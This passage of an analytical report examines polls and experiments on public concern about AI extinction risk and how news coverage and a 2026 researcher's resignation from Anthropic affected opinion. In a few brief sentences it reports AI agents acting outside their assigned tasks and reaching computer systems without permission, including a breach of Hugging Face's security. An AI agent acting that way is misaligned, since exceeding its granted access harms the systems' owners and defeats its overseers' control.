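The paper's title says that existential-risk narratives "do not distract", but the researchers report a weaker result, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. On social media, she said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to that phrase but welcomed the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

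The safest conclusion from the experiments is that reading a few headlines about extinction has little or no effect on how seriously people take present harms. The experiments don't establish that worries about AI reinforce each other, since the rise in concern in the first study was smaller in the third and no longer significant after correction.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public for long, while messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. Their conclusion fits the high ratings for present harms. Their organisations want the public to engage with AI governance, so they had a practical reason to find out which message works. If they are right, extinction warnings compete poorly with present harms for the public's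 attention.

### Newspapers, budgets and lawmakers

The public had been reading about extinction for most of a year when Hoes and Gilardi began their first study, so any lasting effect of that coverage would have reached the control group too. And unlike survey participants, editors, foundations and ministers have to divide fixed amounts of space, money and time.

The best evidence on newspapers is Allaham and colleagues' 27-country count. Among articles that reported harms, about 7% mentioned existential risks and about half mentioned societal risks. Extinction warnings evidently did not push present harms out of the news. They may still have reduced coverage of those harms, particularly in the spring of 2023, and a total over almost three years could hide that. Ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blame reporters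 as well as technology leaders, because reporters invite predictions of disaster.

Some funders of work on present harms gave more after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years. DAIR received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so they may have decided on the August grants before the extinction statement. These groups might also have received more without the warnings. But the figures are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction quickly cut off their funding.

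The evidence is mixed on whether the warnings distracted governments from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, so the White House was still addressing such harms. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park days later, gives the critics more support. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and domestic processes were better suited to present harms. That division of work is reasonable if ministers give the other processes enough attention.

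The distraction argument also reached lawmakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee still thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Its statements are some evidence that politicians heard both sides, and perhaps that the critics' warnings limited the distraction they feared.

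Researchers have not settled whether extinction warnings distract institutions from present harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifestos and links fear of an AI apocalypse to demands for technical research and global containment. The comparison helps explain why the choice of story matters to policy, but it cannot show that one demand displaced another. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still described the matter as contested. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas leave documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. Testing that argument would require following particular officials or committees over time to see what work, if any, they dropped when they took up extinction.

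The division between present and future dangers has also become less clear since 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan put hacked AI assistants on their list of real harms and loss of control on their list of speculative ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside their assigned task and breached Hugging Face's security. A regulator who investigates that kind of failure is addressing both a present harm and the problem that worried many of the letters' signatories.

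## What news items do to concern and to support for safety work

Hoes and Gilardi showed randomly chosen groups a few rewritten headlines and found small effects on concern about extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory showed people articles and videos published by news outlets and reported much larger effects. The Observatory campaigns for public awareness of existential risk, so it has an interest in finding that such coverage works. Its studies also lacked a comparison group, which probably made the effects look larger than they were. Researchers have done much less work on whether coverage makes people willing to pay for safety research.

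### Seven news items in April 2023

In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 350 American adults through Prolific, the paid-survey website that Hoes and Gilardi also used. Fifty people took each of seven surveys, and each survey contained one article or video. Before and after reading or watching it, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the probability that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as raised if AI appeared only in the second list or ranked higher there than in the first.

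| News item | Awareness raised | Rise in mean extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 | 1.3 |
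| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

The group suggested that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants shown an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or *Time* had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys.

Fifty people per item are too few to rank the outlets. The Economist's lead over CNN is only two people, 26 to 24. The gap between CNN's 48% and Fox's 30% is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 37 points, so the results are consistent with anything from no difference between the two outlets to a very large one.

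The 22-point gap between The Economist and Fox has an interval of about 3 to 41 points, which excludes zero. But seven items make 21 possible pairs, and comparing the highest with the lowest after seeing the results will often produce a gap that looks significant by chance. The two Fox items combined are 19 points below the top four, with an interval of roughly 8 to 30. The Fox items probably had less effect on awareness, although this grouping was also chosen after the results were known.

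Even if the items' effects really differed, that would not show that trust was the cause, because the items had different content. In the CNN item, Russell explained why AI experiments must be paused. The Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, which gives a viewer less reason to think about extinction. The ranking of the items also depends on the measure. The Fox video raised concern the least, but it raised the average extinction estimate about as much as The Economist's item did. Testing the effect of trust would require showing people the same text under different outlets' names.

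### What the missing comparison group hides

AI is an obvious answer when people are asked to name causes of extinction just after reading about AI and extinction. The second list may therefore show mainly that participants paid attention.

If a comparison group had read an article about AI that didn't mention extinction, and 10% of them had added AI to their second list anyway, the Economist item's effect would have been about 42 points instead of 52. Nobody knows the real percentage, which might be close to zero or much higher than 10%. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects, so its results also can't show whether participants still thought of AI a month later.

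The group's choice of panel is another problem. A reader commenting on its companion study warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A panel like that will tend to distrust Fox News, whatever Fox reports about AI. Fox's audience might respond more strongly to the same article, and the group suspected that people who trust an outlet may change their estimates more.

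The reader also asked whether the sample was too small. The group replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, such as a rise in awareness from 5% to 50%. That is a reasonable defence of the before-and-after changes, but not of the ranking of outlets, where the differences are much smaller. A larger sample also would not have made up for the lack of a comparison group.

### Support for a pause

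In the companion study, the Existential Risk Observatory asked participants about the pause letter's proposal. The write-up reports 300 participants, but it lists the same seven items with 50 people each, which makes 350.

Before seeing an item, an average of 24% of participants said "yes" when asked whether laboratories should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Afterwards, 39% did. Support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly rose from 22% to 35%. If "maybe" answers are included, support rose from 61% to 73% for a laboratory pause and from 56% to 69% for a government moratorium. A campaigner could therefore quote either 39% or 73% support for a laboratory pause, depending on whether the undecided are counted.

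Support for a laboratory pause was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, in which Russell and Marcus argued for one. In each group, 54% answered "yes". The Economist's item scored highest for awareness but not for support for a pause. Perhaps people support a remedy mainly when the item they have just seen recommends it. This explanation is tentative because each percentage is based on 50 people, and the CNN and CNBC groups may already have been more favourable to a pause.

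Participants also said they were more likely to vote in a referendum on a pause. Those who saw the CNN item or Yudkowsky's article, which called for AI development to be shut down, rated their likelihood of voting 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The two Fox items raised it by only 0.1 and 0.3. These answers measure interest more than support, because a person can turn out to vote against a pause.

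Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* estimated that 51% of Americans would support a temporary pause on some types of AI development and 25% would oppose it. The 51% is about twice the share who said "yes" in the Observatory's survey before seeing any news item. Much of the difference could come from the questions. The Observatory offered "maybe" as an answer and described a specific pause, while Rethink Priorities asked about an unspecified one. Wording may therefore change apparent support for a pause by more than the 15 points the Observatory found after an article or video.

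### The unprompted measure since 2022

The first list that participants write, before they see any news item, also measures unprompted concern. The Existential Risk Observatory has used this measure to track opinion since 2022, as described in its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The group asks people to list, in order of probability, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". An answer counts if it mentions AI, robots or computers, but not if it mentions only "technology".

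The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in summer 2026. If each survey had 300 participants, the total rise is 27 points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 33, which is too large for sampling error to explain. The change from 12% to 15% could be sampling error, since its interval is −2 to 8 points. The latest rise, from 24% to 34%, has an interval of 3 to 17 points, so awareness probably went up in 2026, but by an uncertain amount.

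The post's full title adds, without qualification, that "the curve is steepening", though the group calls this conclusion somewhat speculative. Awareness rose by 10 points in roughly eight months, after rising by 9 points in the previous 20 months. This apparently large acceleration is uncertain because the uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlap, and because one unusually low result in December 2025 would make the earlier rise look too slow and the later one too fast.

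In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory wrongly described the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as "a growth of 178 percent". The second figure is 178% of the first, so the share grew by 78%, or 5.4 percentage points.

These intervals account only for chance in who took part. They don't account for changes in who uses Prolific, or for the possibility that people paid for online tasks notice AI sooner than others because it affects their work. Rethink Priorities adjusted its British results to match the population in age, education, region, ethnicity, gender and vote. The Observatory's posts mention no such adjustment, so its 34% is better evidence about the trend among Prolific users than about the American public.

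The group attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI, a summer of incidents with rogue AI, and the media attention those incidents received. The surveys can't separate these causes. They also can't separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes of the earlier rise, since at least 80% of participants in every April 2023 survey already knew of ChatGPT.

### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard event of 11 March 2026 gave people much longer to consider the argument than a news item does. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.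 Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, but most people's answers did not change. Of the 89 attendees whose two answers could be matched, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from the middle of 40–60% to the middle of the next. The mean, which is less sensitive to that jump, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

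Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it, but two people are too few to show that expertise makes people less worried. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain why the newcomers changed more. They may have learned something that the others already knew, or they may have held their first answers less firmly.

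The audience was very unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Attendees also had to assume, when answering the risk question, that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which may have raised their estimates. About 180 people came, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If people who left early or ignored the second survey were less impressed by the talk, the published figures overstate its effect.

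Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The organisers did not ask what the audience wanted done about the risk, so nobody knows whether the people who became more worried wanted more research, a ban, or something else.

### Jobs and children compared with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms that people can picture in their own lives. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, so they may dismiss a message that reminds them of it. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid escape from human control seems unrealistic to them. And they remember information better when they can connect it to themselves, which is easier with a lost job than with a superintelligent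 machine.

The researchers tested this in October 2025 with 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They showed each of 1,063 Americans four random messages at a time, 15 times, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly.

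Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking shows only how persuasive the themes are relative to each other, and one of the six has to come last even if all are persuasive. The test also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Each theme had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality was so unpopular that it pulled down the mental-health theme, which would otherwise have scored about average. A better-written warning about extinction might similarly have raised that theme's score, although the theme ranked consistently low across groups, which suggests that wording was not the whole problem.

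The researchers' focus groups cast some doubt on their conclusion. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Jobs may therefore be the most compelling theme but not the one that gets people to act. Children's safety may be a better choice for campaigners, since the researchers found that it appealed to both parties and scored well whichever message they used.

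Search data from outside the survey give the argument some support. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the public warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. But levels of stated concern differ less. In the polls they cite, around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and in their own survey of five countries 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. If extinction is a weak theme, that may be because worry about it rarely leads to action, rather than because few people worry about it.

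The researchers published in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026 gave the public concrete examples of AI agents acting outside their instructions. Those incidents could make loss of control seem less abstract, and it might rank higher if the test were repeated. Campaigners who follow the advice may also find that voters who become active over jobs ask for retraining or limits on layoffs, which would not pay for research on keeping AI systems under control.

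### Support for paying for safety research

Pollsters have asked about rules for AI far more often than about money for safety research. One poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, came close to asking about such funding (AIPI, 2025). In January 2025, it asked 1,228 Americans online about an independent foundation to support the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that then housed the US AI Safety Institute. It told them that the agency was "strapped for federal funding" and that the foundation could accept money from companies and philanthropies. Of the respondents, 43% supported the foundation, 18% opposed it and 39% were unsure.

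That is modest support, given that the proposal would cost respondents nothing and the question stressed the agency's lack of money without mentioning any drawbacks. The agency does much besides AI safety, so supporters may have had its other work in mind. The large undecided group suggests that many people had never thought about the matter.

Support for rules was much higher in the same survey. Given a choice between safety mandates for AI companies and no regulation, 73% chose the mandates and 7% no regulation. The questions had different formats, so the 30-point gap between support for mandates (73%) and support for funding (43%) is not exact. Still, it shows that campaigners can't cite support for regulation as support for paying researchers.

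Other polls measure views on public money for AI research in general. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked whether people supported research that involves AI, and then whether they supported federal and industry funding for it.

| Question | Support | Oppose | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
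| AIPI: foundation to support the standards agency | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| AIPI: law to make the AI Safety Institute permanent | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| AIPI: law that also provides for test facilities, prizes and data for research | 47% | 16% | 38% |
| Eom and colleagues: federal funding for research that involves AI | 46.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Eom and colleagues: industry funding for research that involves AI | 52.0% | 24.2% | 23.7% |

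None of these questions included a sum or what the government would give up to pay it. Support for a permanent AI Safety Institute was nine points higher when AIPI described only the institute and its mission than when it described a bill with a list of activities. Some people may have liked the institute but not the extra programmes. The first question also described the institute's safety work at length, while the second covered it in one sentence, which could instead explain the gap.

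Americans may be even less keen on general AI research than the figures from Eom and colleagues suggest. When the polling company Public First tested a range of policies, more people called increased government funding of AI research a bad idea than a good one. The only other policies with that result were a tax on the use of AI models and a ban on new AI research. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports that in March 2020 more Americans supported public funding for AI than opposed it, though supporters were not a majority.

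None of this shows what people think about safety research, since someone who fears AI may want less money for AI in general but more for making it safe. Participants in Eom and colleagues' survey tended to choose safety, transparency and accountability as principles to guide AI research, which suggests that the purpose of the research matters to them.

Eom and colleagues report higher support among people who pay attention to stories about the political or ethical implications of new technologies, a hint that news and support for funding go together. Their summary gives this group's support as 69.9% for federal funding and 55.8% for research, but the two labels are probably swapped, because the same summary gives college graduates' support for federal funding as 68.7%, while the detailed table gives 54.5%. If so, attentive readers' support for federal funding was 55.8%, about nine points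 above the average. These readers may also be better educated or more interested in science to begin with, so the stories need not have caused the difference.

Larger and more recent polls are mostly about rules. Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Gallup's question did include a trade-off, but people may accept slower development more readily than a higher tax bill or a cut to another programme.

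The nearest thing to an experiment on support for safety work involved specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes how AI experts rated a list of statements before and after a randomly assigned reading. Beforehand, only 17% agreed that safety work often "slows important progress and wastes time". None of the four readings clearly changed opinion on this. Two were warnings about advanced AI, one was a warning mainly about other technologies, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Someone can also think safety work is worthwhile without wanting to pay for it.

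Almost no research has tested how coverage affects the general public's support for safety funding. There seems to be no published experiment in which randomly chosen people read news about AI danger and then said whether the government should pay for safety research, or had the chance to donate to it themselves. The Observatory's and Harvard's results measure concern and support for a pause, not support for funding.

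Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between them, compared with the 50 who saw each news item in 2023. Researchers could specify a sum and where it would come from, and ask about safety research separately from AI research in general. To measure actual giving instead of promises, they could also give participants a small bonus to keep or donate to a safety research group or another charity.

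## A resignation that reached the general public, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By the following week his post had more than 170 million views. By then, a majority of Americans were also telling pollsters there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Hardly any pollster had asked the same question shortly before he resigned, so it is hard to tell whether Coxon changed people's minds or drew attention to fears they already had.

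### The resignation and the week that followed

Reports of AI agents reaching real computer systems without permission had appeared all summer. The newsletter Understanding AI described a "steady drumbeat of news" about companies struggling to keep their agents under control. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced models.

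Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought competition made it inadequate, because researchers who could see the hazards carried on, believing a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

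The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the probability at more than 10% over the coming ten years. He thought Anthropic was doing all it could but still had no plan for superintelligence. Hubinger was giving his own estimate for the period to around 2036, whereas Coxon had described what other people believed could happen by about 2030 and gave no probability.

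CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon. On 12 September he told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post collecting reactions to the resignation. The musician Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Amodei published his call for slower development on the day of the BBC interview.

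President Trump said on 11 September that he was not worried about extinction, only about America failing to win in AI, and he later called the fears a hoax. China dismissed the American executives' warnings as "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. On 15 September Sanders appeared at a Washington forum on AI with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with whom he agrees on little else. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* also quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

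### Why this warning spread

Other employees had resigned with similar warnings. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions on its own. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril" from AI and other risks. Understanding AI wrote that Coxon's message reached the general public "for whatever reason". Nobody has since established the reason, so the explanations below are conjectures.

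The most common explanation is that the summer's incidents had prepared the public. Hindustan Times wrote that Coxon "lit a match" to a pile of worrying developments that had not caught the world's attention separately. Readers in September 2026 had recent examples of agents escaping control, unlike readers of Saunders's testimony in 2024. But this doesn't explain why other departures at about the same time had less effect. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon at school, left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He later wrote on X that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this", but he did not become the face of AI safety.

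Coxon also had help. He told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at non-profit groups quickly amplified his statements, and some critics saw a coordinated campaign. This help could explain why the post spread quickly at first. It explains less well why television and celebrities later took an interest, since many of the same people had been giving similar warnings for years without reaching that audience.

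Hubinger's reply may have mattered more. Outsiders find it hard to check what a departing employee says about his colleagues' private beliefs, but Hubinger, a senior colleague, confirmed it within a day. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, describes the wider reaction as a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves voice it once they see others doing so. This fits Coxon's statement that he was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss privately. The idea explains the response inside the industry better than outside it, where most people had no professional reason to keep quiet.

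The wording could have helped too. Coxon's main claim fits in one sentence and includes a date, while Sharma wrote about AI together with other dangers. Another possible cause, mentioned in Understanding AI, is that Americans were already angry about data centre construction.

Coxon's greater success may instead have been largely luck. People share a post partly because others have shared it, so a small early advantage can grow very large, and in another week Benton's message might have spread instead. A record of who shared each researcher's post in the first few hours would help separate these explanations. For example, if AI safety groups had promoted Benton and Sharma just as hard, the groups' support could not explain why Coxon was more successful.

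The post had 170 million views, but fewer people than that read the warning. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several views.

### A policy problem or a *Terminator* story

Stanciuc's report, published on the technology site The Next Web the day after the resignation, presented AI danger as a real risk. It explained the danger as a trap in which no company thinks it can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whichever company worried least. The report was less accurate about Hubinger. He had written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, but Stanciuc dropped the qualification and wrote that it was not on a path to a solution. She also called his remarks unprompted, although he was replying to Coxon.

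On the same day, the *Guardian* ran an analysis of how seriously to take the warnings. According to SmarterArticles, the newspaper's technology editor consulted Stuart Russell and the former British defence secretary Des Browne, as well as sceptics including Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute. Wachter called *Terminator* scenarios a large distraction from real issues, much the same objection she had made to the extinction warnings of 2023.

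Wachter's comparison describes Coxon's argument poorly, since the argument was about competition between companies and did not need a machine that hates people. But the sentences reporters quoted most often did not explain how AI would kill anyone, so readers had to imagine that for themselves, and many would have known a mechanism only from films. Reporters could have filled that gap with the summer's incidents, which showed in a limited way how agents given one task ended up doing something else.

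### The Politico poll

The most widely quoted poll came from the news organisation Politico, which published it on 16 September. The research firm Public First had questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the main results:

| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Share of adults |
|---|---|
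| It will almost certainly happen | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| All other answers | 37% |

Most headlines used the figure of 63%, which is the sum of the top three answers. Without "moderate", the figure is 37%, so a journalist could truthfully report either that most Americans saw a risk of destruction or that most did not see a significant risk. Only 17% thought destruction almost certain.

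Neither total is correct, because the answers had no probabilities attached. Hubinger's 10% might sound moderate to one person and terrifying to another. The question was also whether AI would destroy humanity "someday", which could mean in five years or five hundred. *Talking Points Memo*'s "AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?" cautioned that majority opinion is not a good guide to reality on this subject, and took the result as a sign of how deep negative feeling about AI had become. That is a reasonable reading of the 17%, some of whom may have chosen the most extreme answer to show their dislike of AI.

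Several reports blurred the differences between the answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had an accurate headline, but its summary said that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk". In fact, 26% had chosen that answer and 37% had chosen something worse. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented a judgment about risk as terror, although a person can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it.

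Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the poll, used both frames. Its headline referred to an "AI apocalypse", but the article explained that the more immediate danger was handing decisions to systems that people cannot reliably control. The 2015 stories about Musk's gift followed the same pattern, often pairing a headline about robots with a practical explanation.

On policy, 48% agreed that AI was good enough already and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. The Blaze's figures show a gap between the two political sides, although it stressed how closely they agreed. Adding the three answers that indicated at least a moderate risk gives 61% for Trump's 2024 voters and 72% for voters on the left. A pause had the support of 44% of the Trump voters and 58% of those on the left.

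Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain, so Americans were more likely than most to give that answer. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from Romania, nevertheless began by reporting that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted one. Its headline described a panic spreading around the world, though a survey taken once in each country cannot show whether panic is spreading.

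### Different questions do not make a trend

SmarterArticles wrote that the week of the resignation "did move the numbers". Its evidence was a comparison of the Politico poll with an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Other polls make a rise from 53% to 63% in eleven months look less plausible.

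| When | Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument (Jain) | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First | Risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
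| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Most of the movement in these figures is much more likely to come from differences between the questions than from fear of AI halving by early summer and then nearly tripling by the end of September. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can call it unlikely, describe it as a moderate risk and be very concerned about it without contradicting themselves. The samples also differed, as Jain's poll covered registered voters and the others covered all adults.

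Someone making the same mistake could argue that the resignation reassured people. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reported in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, in a poll by YouGov and *The Economist*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was developing too fast when the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. The drop probably has more to do with how the pollsters recruited people and worded the question than with a calmer public.

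Chapman University's annual survey of American fears included questions specifically about AI for the first time this year, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report. AI harming the political process ranked third, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, a radio host asked whether AI was "climbing the ranks" of fears, and the correspondent agreed, but neither fear had an earlier rank to compare with.

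NORC interviewed 1,221 adults for Chapman between 7 and 21 April, five months before Coxon resigned, so the survey can't measure the effect of the resignation. About half of respondents were afraid or very afraid of each of the two AI harms (51.9% and 49.7%), compared with 61.1% for corrupt government officials, the leading fear. This is good evidence that many Americans were already afraid of AI in the spring, including its effects on elections and the economy.

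The link between using AI and fearing it also depends on the question asked. In the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. But YouGov had earlier found that 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

### Questions asked more than once

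Repeating a question in the same words removes most of these problems. The best comparison of opinion before and after the resignation comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from the university's March poll, so six months of incidents and warnings had apparently made little difference.

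The warnings may still have affected fear of extinction, because a person can expect a useful chatbot this year and a catastrophe later. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, but there is no March figure to compare this with. Even after Coxon's warning, when the pollster asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

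YouGov has a longer series of polls on extinction. In November 2023, 43% of the 1,989 American adults it surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). A year later the figure was 36% in a survey with the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* So concern about extinction did not rise steadily after ChatGPT appeared, and may have fallen for a time.

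YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. A 19-point change is too large to be sampling error unless the survey included very few liberals. But the two figures are nearly three years apart, and in that time liberals had many reasons besides the resignation to become more worried, including dislike of technology executives and of a president who promoted AI.

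Another YouGov report, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), covers a poll taken on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. The gap between the parties is wider than in the Politico poll. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have encouraged Republicans to play down the risks, though the wider gap could also be due to the different questions the two polls asked.

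Concern about AI was rising before the public had heard of Coxon. Pew Research Center's June survey found that a majority of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Gallup found that attitudes became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could provide a firmer test, because the centre asked about 1,300 adults the same main questions in February–March and again in June–July. If the centre repeats them, researchers will be able to compare any change after September with the change already under way in the first half of the year.

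### How important the issue became to voters

Jain's poll showed that before the resignation, most voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction still ranked other issues above it. The pollster David Shor then reported that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. The year's rise may have been small, however, and AI still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues Shor tracks, roughly level with crime. Mowshowitz, who wants people to take AI risk seriously, also thought the salience of AI remained low.

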